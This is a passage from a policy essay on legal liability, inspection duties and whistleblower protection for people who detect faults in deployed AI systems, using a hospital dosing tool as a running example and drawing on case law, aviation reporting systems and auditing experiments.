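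A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made such claims easier. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 after member states and Parliament failed to agree. Under its main presumption, a victim would normally still have had to prove fault, but the court could then have presumed that the fault had led to the AI system's output. Courts could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presumed fault if a defendant refused. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) describes the directive as a presumption of fault for those who operate AI, which is broader than its main presumption. Without the directive, claims against deployers depend on the law of each member state.

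### When a deployer keeps using the system after a warning

Suppose the head of pharmacy had read the pharmacist's email and left the tool on for everyone. The hospital could have avoided the danger by having pharmacists work out doses by hand for patients with severe kidney disease. If it treats 30 such patients a year, each with five orders, and each calculation takes $10 worth of a pharmacist's time, the precaution costs $1,500 a year. With a possible loss of $5 million, the precaution is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of an injury by more than 0.03 percentage points. Few defendants could argue that it was unreasonable once they had the email.

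Before the warning, the hospital might have defended itself by saying it had relied on a reputable supplier. After the warning, this defence is weak against claims by kidney patients, though it may still hold against claims by others. Once the AI Act's duty to suspend a risky system applies, patients in the EU will also be able to cite that duty as a standard for what a careful deployer does.

Telling staff to be more careful is probably not enough. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant in a simulated fire followed a guide robot towards a blocked exit instead of a clearly marked safe one, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. He argues that deployers should be liable if they put a person in charge of an AI system without giving them a workable way to check it. Otherwise that person becomes a "liability sponge", as when prosecutors charged the backup driver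 after Uber's fatal crash while the company settled with the family. A hospital that responds to a warning only by reminding its nurses to watch for wrong doses shifts much of the blame to them while hardly reducing the danger.

The developer might try to blame the hospital for continuing to use the tool. US courts sometimes treat a deployer's knowing decision as the sole legal cause of an injury, but they are less likely to do so if the developer could have foreseen that decision. A company that knows its tool runs all weekend in understaffed wards can probably foresee that a hospital will keep using it. Juries often divide the responsibility. In *Benavides*, the jury assigned Tesla a third of it, even though McGee, the driver, admitted that he had not been watching the road. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer owes the victim full compensation for damage that its defect caused, even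 if somebody else contributed. It can then seek a share from the hospital under national law.

### Should the operator or the developer pay?

Htin wants developers to carry much of the burden because they can often prevent harm at the lowest total cost. For example, if manual dosing costs each hospital $1,500 a year and repairing the dosing tool costs $60,000, the repair costs less in the first year once more than 40 hospitals use the tool. But the hospitals can start manual dosing that afternoon, so a rule that makes only the developer pay could leave patients unprotected until the repair is finished.

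De Chiara and colleagues study this trade-off in a mathematical model. An expert, such as a surgeon, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that benefits her but may harm a patient. She can consult an AI system and then decide whether to spend effort checking its recommendation, though a check may miss an error. The developer can invest in accuracy, but the expert cannot observe how much. A reliable system is always right, and an unreliable one guesses between two answers. If the system is reliable with probability ρ, it is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2.

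For example, a risky operation might earn the surgeon $10,000 but do $100,000 of harm if it goes wrong, as it does for 10% of patients. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the original model.) If ρ is 0.8, the AI system is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of harm falls to about 1.2% when the system recommends the operation and rises to 50% when it advises against it.

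If the surgeon must pay for the harm, she operates in the first case, where the expected harm is about $1,200, and refuses in the second, where it is $50,000. If the developer must pay and she cares only about money, she operates in both cases, because she keeps the $10,000 either way. But if a failed operation also costs her $30,000 in lost reputation, she refuses in the second case, because her expected loss of $15,000 is more than the $10,000 she would earn.

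De Chiara and colleagues find that making the operator liable gives her the right incentives to choose and to check, but gives the developer no reason to invest in accuracy. Making the developer liable provides that reason. They conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads operators to check the system. Once the basic technology is accurate enough that checking is no longer worth the effort, the developer should be liable.

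Some of their other results are less intuitive. Developer liability can make experts use AI too little, because an expert who expects to have little reason to check it may fear for her reputation if it fails. A better system can do harm if it leads people to stop checking while checking is still worthwhile. And if experts become better at catching errors, the developer may invest less in preventing them, so a hospital with excellent inspectors could end up with a worse tool.

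Results in this field depend heavily on what people can observe and afford. De Chiara and colleagues cite a 2005 model by Hay and Spier in which making only a product's users liable works perfectly if they can pay for the harm and everyone can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety. Hospitals can often pay, but they can seldom see how well a company tested its software. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2022) find that stricter liability for self-driving cars can slow the overall improvement in their safety.

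The model by De Chiara and colleagues also leaves out reporting. In it, an expert who catches an error discards the output, and the developer learns nothing. The pharmacist's catch was worth more because it could lead to a repair for every hospital. If operators' reports improve the system for everyone, the case for encouraging operators to check it is stronger than in the model. There are other ways to encourage checking than making operators pay for every failure, which might discourage hospitals from using a tool that is safer on average than their own staff.

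De Chiara and colleagues consider a compromise in which the developer pays unless the operator failed to supervise the system. With this rule available, making the operator liable outright is better in fewer situations, mainly those where her reputation hardly affects her choices. The rule's weakness is that a court has to find out afterwards whether anyone really checked. If a hospital's pharmacists record their own dose, the tool's dose and the reason for any difference, the court could find this out from the records.

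## What does the inspector risk by reporting or staying silent?

Suppose the pharmacist had corrected her three orders and told nobody. If a patient later lost his hearing, his lawyers might ask why she had kept quiet. If she reports the fault, she risks annoying her employer and being contacted by the company's lawyers. How serious these risks are depends largely on whom the inspector works for.

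| Position | Example | Main risk of silence | Main risk of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's employee | Hospital pharmacist | Discipline, or a claim by one of her own patients | Losing her job |
| Independent professional | Engineer whom a hospital hires to test a tool | A claim by someone the test was meant to protect | Breaching the client's confidentiality |
| Certifying body or official inspector | Body that certifies medical devices | A claim by victims, though US officials have wide immunity | A legal challenge from the company |
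| Outside researcher | Academic who tests a chatbot | Almost none | A closed account or a lawsuit |

### When an inspector owes care to strangers

US law rarely holds people liable for failing to help a stranger. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who got caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the stop button beside them, and he died ten days later. In most states, such riders would not be liable, but a firm that had agreed to inspect the escalator could be liable for substantial damages.

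The usual rule for inspectors is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's earlier summary of the law on injuries. It applies to anyone who undertakes, for pay or for free, to provide a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. If they do the work carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, they are liable if at least one of these is true:

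- Their carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- They had taken on a duty that their client owed to the third person.
- The harm happened because the client or the third person relied on their work.

In one of the Restatement's examples, a company hires an inspector to check the lift in its office building. He checks it carelessly and reports that it is in good condition. The lift falls and injures one of the company's workers, who can sue the inspector's firm even though the worker never hired it.

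The duty goes no further than what the inspector agreed to do. In the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Charles Grogan v. Daniel Uggla, et al* (2017), a guest fell from a second-storey deck when the railing collapsed. The builder had used interior finishing nails, and a home inspector had recently checked the railing and found it firm. The guest lost the case against the inspector because the inspector had promised a visual inspection for his client's benefit, not a check against the building code. A claim that the inspector gave false information also failed, because he had missed the defect but had never stated that the railing was safe. He would have faced more legal risk if he had issued a safety certificate.

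According to a separate opinion at the Tennessee Supreme Court, the vast majority of US jurisdictions analyse careless inspections under section 324A, but the results vary. In *Wilson v. Rebsamen Ins., Inc* (1997), the Arkansas Supreme Court held that consultants who agree to carry out safety inspections owe a duty of care to the workers on the site. In a Michigan decision reproduced on Justia, the court refused to hold insurers to the same duty, because an insurer does not undertake to provide an inspection service merely by checking a customer's premises for fire hazards.

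No court seems to have applied section 324A to someone who inspected an AI system, so we can only reason by analogy. Suppose a hospital hires an engineer to confirm that the dosing tool is safe for kidney patients. He types in some values, never tries an empty field, and certifies the tool. An injured patient would have a good case against him. The case would be much weaker if he had agreed only to check that the software ran on the hospital's computers. An academic who tests the tool for a paper is more like the Michigan insurers, since she has promised nobody a safety check. The section covers only physical harm, so it wouldn't help a family whose benefits a welfare tool had wrongly stopped.

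The pharmacist owes her own patients a duty of care because she is their pharmacist. If she noticed the pattern and told nobody, and a nurse then gave one of those patients a toxic dose at the weekend, the patient could argue that a careful pharmacist would have spoken up. The hospital would normally have to pay any damages, since employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work, but her licensing board could still discipline her. A patient at another hospital would have a weaker claim against her because she neither created the danger nor undertook to protect him from it.

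An independent professional usually fulfils the legal duty by telling the client. ConstructionRisk's *Engineer did not have duty to report to the public* (2011) describes a case in which an engineer had to test a plant's emissions properly and report the results correctly to its owner, but did not have to tell the public. By the same reasoning, an engineer who reports the dosing fault to the hospital may have done all that tort law requires, even if the hospital ignores the report. Professional ethics can require more. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to notify an appropriate authority if someone endangers life by overruling their judgment.

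### The certifier in the breast implant case

In the EU, organisations called notified bodies check whether certain products and their makers comply with EU rules. The leading case on what they owe to the public began in Germany in 2008, when Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants made in France. Two years later, the French authorities established that the manufacturer had used industrial silicone. She had the implants removed and, because the manufacturer was insolvent, sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had audited its quality system, for €40,000. She argued that TÜV Rheinland would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at the delivery notes and invoices.

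The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its own obligations, such as deciding whether the certificate could stand. The court also held that the body's work was meant to protect patients. National law would determine whether patients could claim damages, but it could not treat such claims worse than similar domestic ones or make them practically impossible.

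Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but in 2020, in another case over the same implants, it accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to some of the women.

*Schmitt* gives inspectors a reason to write to the notified body that certified the device as well as to the manufacturer. Before the pharmacist's report arrives, the notified body might answer a patient's claim by saying that nothing had suggested a problem. Once it knows of three wrong doses with the same cause, it has to act. Its duty to check is also stricter than it was at the time of *Schmitt*, because the current Medical Device Regulation requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

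The judgment concerned implants and an older directive, so it too is an analogy for AI, though a close one for a dosing tool that is itself a medical device. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen discuss its wider implications for certification in EU law in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*. Under the AI Act, however, the developers of most systems for listed uses, including welfare, will assess their own products, so a claimant whose benefits had stopped would have no certifier to sue.

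### How far official inspectors are immune

A US federal inspector who carelessly misses a fault at work almost never has to pay personally, because federal law makes the government the defendant instead. The government can then rely on the discretionary function exception, which protects it from claims over its employees' policy choices.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) set limits on that exception. Kevan Berkovitz, a small child, caught severe polio from an oral vaccine. His family claimed that one federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the required safety data, and that the FDA had knowingly released an unsafe batch. The Court unanimously let the case continue because the exception applies only if officials had a choice and that choice involved public policy. They had no choice about the safety data, since the rules required the agency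 to have it before issuing a licence. The family also alleged that the FDA had a policy of testing every batch and blocking any that failed. If so, the officials had no choice about blocking an unsafe batch either.

In a brief, the U.S. Department of Justice cites an earlier Supreme Court decision, *Varig Airlines*, which treated how much an agency supervises private companies' safety procedures as a basic regulatory choice. But the department acknowledges in the same brief that after *Berkovitz*, government inspectors have no discretion to knowingly approve violations.

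The remaining protection is strong, as a New Hampshire case shows. In 1979, a machine injured a worker at a shoe factory that federal workplace inspectors had visited. According to the First Circuit's *Irving v. United States*, her claim against the government went to a three-day trial in 1985, and the judge then took almost three years to decide that the exception barred it. An appeals panel told him to reconsider in light of *Berkovitz*, but he concluded that it made no difference, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Irving v. United States Opposition*. The full appeals court ruled for the government in 1998.

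These cases did not involve AI either, but their reasoning applies to it fairly easily. If an FDA official reads the pharmacist's letter and decides that other hazards are more urgent, the government is probably immune. It may not be immune if the agency clears a dosing tool without a test report that its own rules require.

State and local officials depend on state law, which can protect them in another way. In *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS*, the Kansas courts treated the state's duty to investigate reports of child abuse as one owed to the public at large, not to any particular child, unless the agency has taken on a duty to that child by an act or agreement. A Kansas welfare office might make a similar argument if it ignored a caseworker's warning about its software.

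### Should the overseer take the blame?

Courts and employers also have to decide how to treat a person who was supposed to check an AI system's output and missed an error. Narayanan and Potkewitz (2024) write in *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* that experts may be responsible if they could have anticipated the failure and overridden the system. This seems fair, and it gives experts a reason to check. A hospital that pays a specialist to review a tool's answers can reasonably expect the specialist to examine them before signing off.

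A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators took much of the blame, although a light on their panel had led them to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

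Suppose a radiologist has to approve the reports of an AI tool that looks for lung tumours. Her screen shows the words "no tumour found" and a box for her signature, but not the scan. The tool has missed a tumour. She could foresee that it would miss some, because every such tool does, and she could have clicked "disagree". But she had no way of knowing that this report was wrong.

In this case, both sides agree she is not to blame for missing the tumour. Narayanan and Potkewitz use nearly the same example, and would hold an overseer liable only if she had enough opportunity, experience and ability to override the system. Their position is therefore closer to Elish's than it first appears.

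It is harder to judge whether she should have signed at all, since she knew she could not check the report. She deserves some of the blame if she runs the department and could have insisted on seeing the scans. But if she is a trainee who would have lost her post for refusing, the hospital deserves most of it, because it asked her to approve something she couldn't see. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, gives a broader reason to look beyond the individual, arguing that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them.

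Even if she has the scans, whether she is to blame depends on how much time she has to read them. If she has to sign 60 reports in an eight-hour shift, and each scan takes ten minutes to open and read, checking them all would take ten hours. The hospital has then given her the power to override the tool without enough time to use it. But if she had the scan and plenty of time, and still missed an obvious tumour, she was negligent, even if automation bias explains her mistake.

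Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, either the legal authority or the technical means was missing. Legal authority was usually missing for informational, economic and societal harms, and technical means for physical harms and for AI agents. This supports Elish's suspicion that the people closest to a system often cannot control it. However, the 80% probably overstates how rarely people step in, because the data leave out incidents that an overseer prevented by stopping the system in time.

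The backup driver in Uber's fatal crash is a real example of the dispute. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Unlike the radiologist, she could see the road and reach the brake, so it is hard to call her blameless. But Uber had put her in the car alone and supervised her poorly, and no court convicted anyone for that.

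### What a report can cost

Retaliation is the most obvious danger for employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, a common problem in retaliation cases because an employer can nearly always give another reason.

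Confidentiality obligations are a risk for contractors as well as employees. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* refers to allegations that AI companies use severance and nondisclosure agreements that discourage disclosures. Sometimes the law requires silence. In Tennessee, a home inspector can face discipline for sharing inspection results without the client's approval, so the inspector in *Grogan* could not freely have warned the guests about the deck.

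The pharmacist's most sensitive information is about her patients. US privacy rules let hospital staff give patient information to a health oversight agency if they believe in good faith that the care is endangering patients. The exception does not cover giving it to a journalist. US rules also forbid makers of certified health-record software to stop users from discussing its safety, but a separate dosing tool may not need certification.

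A company could also sue her for defamation. Truth is a defence, and a report to a regulator usually has some legal protection if she makes it in good faith, whereas a post on social media usually does not. Her risk also depends on her wording. She can use her records to prove the statement "The tool suggested 80 mg every eight hours, and our protocol requires no further dose", but she has no evidence for an accusation about what others know, such as "The company knows that it is deafening people".

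Outside researchers have no job with the developer to lose, but they need access to its product. Stanford HAI reports that many AI companies use legal restrictions to discourage outsiders from probing or testing their models. A researcher who breaks the terms of service may lose the account she needs to show that the fault is real.

### Whom the protections leave out

Most of the new whistleblower rules protect people who work for AI developers. A typical domain inspector works for a deployer.

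| Protection | Position in November 2026 | Whom it protects | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors | Patients, most outside researchers, and public bodies themselves |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees of frontier developers who work on critical safety risks | Contractors, the developer's other staff, clinicians and all other deployer staff |
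| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 2027 | Nobody, as it has no whistleblower provision of its own | Everyone, though general state law helps some |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, not yet law | Current and former staff, and probably contractors | Patients, outside researchers and public bodies |
| Company safe harbours | Voluntary | Researchers who follow the company's rules | Anyone whose work falls outside those rules |

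The EU directive is the broadest. Employers may not punish people for reports those people had reasonable grounds to believe were true. An employer that dismisses someone after a report has to prove it had another reason. The directive can also protect people against claims for defamation or the disclosure of trade secrets. It covers going to the press only in some situations, for example if the authority failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

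The main gap in the EU's whistleblower directive is that it protects only reports of breaches of certain EU laws, and a malfunction is not always a breach. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so a caseworker who sees a welfare tool making mistakes may have to identify a breach in another area on the directive's list, such as data protection, to be protected. The pharmacist is better off because the list includes product safety and medical devices. She must still keep her patients' identities confidential, since the directive does not change the rules on medical confidentiality.

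SB 53 is much narrower. Sayidali and colleagues object that it protects safety warnings only if they concern catastrophic risks. It also protects reports that a developer has broken SB 53. But a fault that deafened 40 patients would not meet the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties, even if a frontier developer made the tool. Clinicians in California have to rely on an older state law that protects health workers who complain about the quality of care.

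New York's general whistleblower law partly makes up for what the RAISE Act omits. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it applies to substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety even if no one has broken a law. But the danger must come from an activity, policy or practice of the employer. The law would probably cover a pharmacist who reports that her hospital has left a faulty tool running. It may not cover her if the hospital has already restricted the tool and she reports only the company that made it.

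No U.S. federal law protects people who report AI dangers in general, although some protect reports about particular products, such as safety defects in vehicles. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate in May 2025. It would protect people who report violations of federal law or failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not read that phrase as requiring a catastrophe, and praise the bill for banning agreements that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration.

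It is less clear whom the bill would cover. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists contractors as well as current and former employees of AI companies, whereas Sayidali and colleagues describe contractor protection as an improvement in a later version. The Senate Judiciary Committee says the bill would protect people who develop or deploy AI, so hospital staff might qualify too. Congress should make this explicit, because otherwise a court would have to decide whether a hospital with a dosing tool counts as an AI employer.

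Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that both parties will be interested in AI safety in the next Congress, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because government will be divided.

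These laws are of little use to a public body, which cannot be fired. The Austin school district could complain about Waymo without that risk, but its staff could lose their jobs. The Texas law for public employees protects them only when they report violations by their own employer or another public employee. It would not have covered a transport clerk who sent the bus footage to NHTSA without permission, because the violations were Waymo's.

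The proposal that Stanford HAI describes includes two kinds of safe harbour for outside researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its system in good faith, and under a technical one, it promises not to close their accounts for it. One of the researchers behind the proposal says both have worked well in computer security. But a company's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies whose software is part of the same system. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. Someone looking for wrong antibiotic doses may not be doing security research, so a useful safe harbour would have to cover ordinary errors too.

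## What makes inspectors report and developers act?

Suppose the pharmacist spends two hours on her report, worth $120 of her time, and runs a 1% risk of losing her job, which would cost her $50,000. The report costs her $620 on average. If it lowers the chance of a $5 million injury at other hospitals by one percentage point, patients there gain $50,000 on average, while she gains only the knowledge that she did the right thing. A rule that cut her risk of losing her job to 0.1% would reduce her average cost to $170, even if no one paid her for reporting.

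Fear is only one of the obstacles to reporting. Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, reviewed the first five years of a confidential reporting system at Denmark's aviation authority, where he was a director. He lists four influences on whether people report: whether they know the system, find it easy to use, fear the consequences, and see any value in it. A developer has some control over how easy the system is to use and most of the control over its value, because few people keep reporting faults that nobody repairs.

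### Why a developer may prefer not to know

A company that learns of a fault has to repair it or face a much stronger claim if someone gets hurt, so it can be cheaper not to look. Suppose monitoring the dosing tool at every hospital costs $20,000 a year. There is a 10% chance that the tool has a serious fault. Monitoring would find the fault, and the company could repair it for $60,000. An unrepaired fault has a 10% chance of causing a $5 million injury during the year.

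If the company monitors the tool and repairs what it finds, it spends $26,000 on average, which is $20,000 plus 10% of $60,000. If it doesn't monitor, the average harm to patients is $50,000. Monitoring is worth it for society, but the company compares its $26,000 with the damages it expects to pay. The table uses assumed win rates for victims of 20% if the company is liable only for faults it knew about, and 80% if it is also liable for faults it should have known about.

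| Rule | Company's cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring and repair | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability mainly for known faults | $10,000 | $26,000 | Not monitoring |
| Liability also for what it should have known | $40,000 | $26,000 | Monitoring |
| Liability mainly for known faults, plus a duty to monitor | $30,000 | $26,000 | Monitoring |

The last row assumes a $200,000 fine and a 10% chance that an authority catches a company that doesn't monitor. Without the fine, monitoring costs less than not monitoring once victims win more than 52% of the cases in which the company didn't know. Courts in negligence cases usually accept constructive knowledge, meaning that the company should have known, so this rule can give companies a financial reason to monitor even if no inspector writes a letter. EU device law also requires manufacturers to monitor their products after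 sale.

An inspector's report works like monitoring the company didn't ask for. Once the company has the report, ignoring the fault would cost it $500,000 on average if victims then always won their claims, so repairing the fault is cheaper. The company can still discourage reports, for example by offering a reporting form only for security flaws.

Monitoring also leaves records that a victim's lawyers can use. Suppose the company investigates an alert, wrongly dismisses it and later has to explain this to a jury. If such mistakes add $20,000 to the average cost of monitoring, the total rises to $46,000, so not monitoring is again cheaper, even under the stricter rule.

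One response is to give developers immunity in return for openness. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes two such bills, neither of them law when he wrote. California's SB 813 would give developers a defence in injury suits if a private body chartered by the state's attorney general had certified them. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors their products make when licensed professionals use them, provided the developers publish details such as known failure modes and don't act recklessly.

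Immunity would encourage a company to look for faults, but it could remove the reason to repair them. In the example, a fully immune company that found the fault would save $60,000 by not repairing it. The RISE Act's exception for recklessness might prevent this after a confirmed report. But the bill would also make the professionals legally responsible for the errors, so the pharmacist and her hospital would bear the cost of a fault that only the developer can repair. Any immunity should at least depend on the company promptly investigating and repairing faults.

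### Limited immunity for pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after a misunderstanding between its pilots and air traffic control, and all 92 people on board died. NASA (2021) recounts that a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after an identical misunderstanding. The crew told United, but the airline had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

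The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a reporting programme the next year. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency decided that more people would report if the reports went instead to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) accepts reports from anyone involved in aviation, including mechanics and flight attendants.

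The form has a strip with the reporter's name. NASA stamps the strip with the date, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy, unless the report describes a crime or an accident. The FAA doesn't ask for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone, with the same two exceptions. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still investigate and record it, but the pilot can produce the receipt to avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The receipt protects the pilot only if they reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, and have no violation on record from the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence.

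By 2017, the system had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, according to NASA (2017). That is about one alert for every 234 reports. The FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

These figures measure reports and warnings, not truthfulness or accidents prevented. There was no comparison group of pilots without immunity, so nobody can tell how many would have reported anyway. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article in an online aviation safety reference, also warns against statistical claims based only on how often a problem appears in the reports.

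The immunity would help only some inspectors of AI. Pilots often report their own mistakes, for which the FAA could punish them. The pharmacist is reporting a company's mistake, and she worries mainly about her employer. A similar rule would be more useful to a nurse who had given a wrong dose on the tool's advice and might otherwise hide the mistake. Unlike a developer's engineers, who are not at risk from the antibiotic, pilots also share the danger.

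The system's use of experts would be easier to copy. The analysts who read the reports together have over 175,000 hours of flying experience, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. A national system for AI would need pharmacists for dosing tools, caseworkers for welfare tools and transport staff for bus-routing tools, which would be expensive. NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* notes that the same principles work within a single company, so the first systems could be smaller, such as one run by a large hospital group.

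### Denmark with and without confidentiality

Denmark offers a better test of confidentiality because incident reports there lost it and later regained it. In 1997, the freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. According to Christensen, there were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. Fear of publicity probably explains much of the fall, but the accident investigation board had also stopped giving the authority supplementary information.

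A Danish law that took effect in August 2001 made flight safety reporting compulsory, banned the authorities from disclosing reports, and protected people who reported from prosecution based on their reports. Breaching this confidentiality is an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

Over the next two years, reports of problems in flight rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference. The authority received 3,617 reports in 2002. About 870 of them (24%) concerned air traffic control, including many of a kind that people had not reported before. The paper gives no earlier total for air traffic control, so it doesn't show how much those reports increased.

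The increase also does not show the effect of confidentiality alone, because the law introduced compulsory reporting and protection from prosecution at the same time. The halving after 1997 is stronger evidence, because it followed the loss of confidentiality and predated the other two changes.

The reports revealed many cases in which aircraft entered a runway by mistake or nearly did so. The authority found that leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout accounted for most of the problem. A safety campaign began in autumn 2002. Reported runway incursions by private Danish aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

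Reported runway incursions doubled in 2003, but actual incursions may not have, because a campaign that tells pilots about a problem also prompts them to report it. The later fall is more encouraging. It is unlikely to reflect a general loss of interest in reporting, because the system received an average of about 3,700 reports a year until early 2007. But both changes are in the number of reports, and the authority had no independent measure of incursions.

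Prosecution can discourage staff from reporting incidents, as a case in the Netherlands shows. In 1998, a Delta Air Lines crew taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake when they saw another aircraft ahead. Dutch authorities prosecuted three air traffic controllers in 2000. Flight International cites the effect on incident reports as evidence that staff learn from such cases to avoid drawing attention to themselves. The journalist Moxon quotes Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, describing the result as a "don't get caught" culture.

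The Danish results support keeping the names of people who report AI failures secret and guaranteeing this by law. They also suggest that a promise of secrecy offers little protection if a freedom of information request can override it. A welfare office, as a public body, would need to check whether such a request could reveal its caseworkers' names before promising to keep them secret.

### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

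More reports are useful only if they are true. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured both how truthful reports were and the harm they were supposed to prevent.

Gujarat requires certain industrial plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results risked losing the client. Researchers randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a different system. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

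Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

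Because the selection was random, the difference is very likely due to the new system. But the researchers changed the assignment, the pay and the checks together, so we cannot tell from the trial how much each contributed. The trial also tested auditors whose job was to report, not employees who volunteer a warning.

The closest parallel in AI is a certifier that the developer chooses and pays, as medical device manufacturers do in the EU. Haykel fears that the private certifiers in California's bill would compete for clients by being lenient, and Gujarat's old system shows how badly that can go. An authority could instead assign certifiers at random and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into.

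The pharmacist is more independent than Gujarat's auditors were, because the hospital, not the company, pays her. However, a manager who bought the tool may not welcome bad news about it. A hospital could copy the repeat measurements by having a second pharmacist check a random sample of the doses she approved. This would be harder for a tool that ranks welfare claims, because two careful caseworkers may disagree about the right ranking.

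### What confidentiality costs injured people

Suppose a patient loses his hearing and a law like Denmark's keeps the pharmacist's report secret. His lawyers cannot see the report, and they may never learn that the hospital and the company had a warning. The secrecy that encouraged the pharmacist to report also makes it harder for the patient to win his case. It hurts the public too, because journalists cannot check whether the authority acted on the warnings it received.

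Defenders of confidentiality reply that the law can protect the act of reporting without hiding the facts. The FAA cannot use a pilot's report, but it can use radar recordings of the same flight. Similarly, under US patient safety law, if a hospital sends an analysis of an error to a registered patient safety organisation, most courts cannot order the analysis to be disclosed, but the patient's own medical records remain available. The injured man could still obtain his kidney results, the tool's suggestion and the nurse's record of each dose.

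This answer is good if he needs to prove what happened to him, but poor if he needs to prove what the company knew. In that case he has to show that the company received the report, and his medical records cannot show that a pharmacist elsewhere had told it about the same fault a month earlier.

The law should therefore protect the reporter more than the recipient. A court could let his lawyers see the company's copy with the pharmacist's name removed, and bar her employer from using it to discipline her. The hospital's internal analysis of its mistakes could stay confidential, as it often does now. Some hospitals might still hesitate to warn a developer, because their letter could later show that they also knew about the danger. That risk seems acceptable, because a confidential warning that a developer could safely ignore would do little for patients.

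An authority can also publish what it learns without breaking confidentiality. Denmark's aviation authority issues an anonymised report every year and has included its own responses since 2004.

### Compulsory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users

Several proposals would apply these lessons to AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, recommends requiring developers to report harmful events and allowing users to do so. A government agency would collect the reports and pass each one to the regulator that knows the field, so a report on a dosing tool could go to the FDA.

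The developer would first decide whether an event met the criteria. Voluntary reports would let the agency check that decision. For example, it could ask why a company had not mentioned a fault that three hospitals had described. Without this check, a duty to report could give companies even more reason not to look for faults, since they cannot report what they have not noticed.

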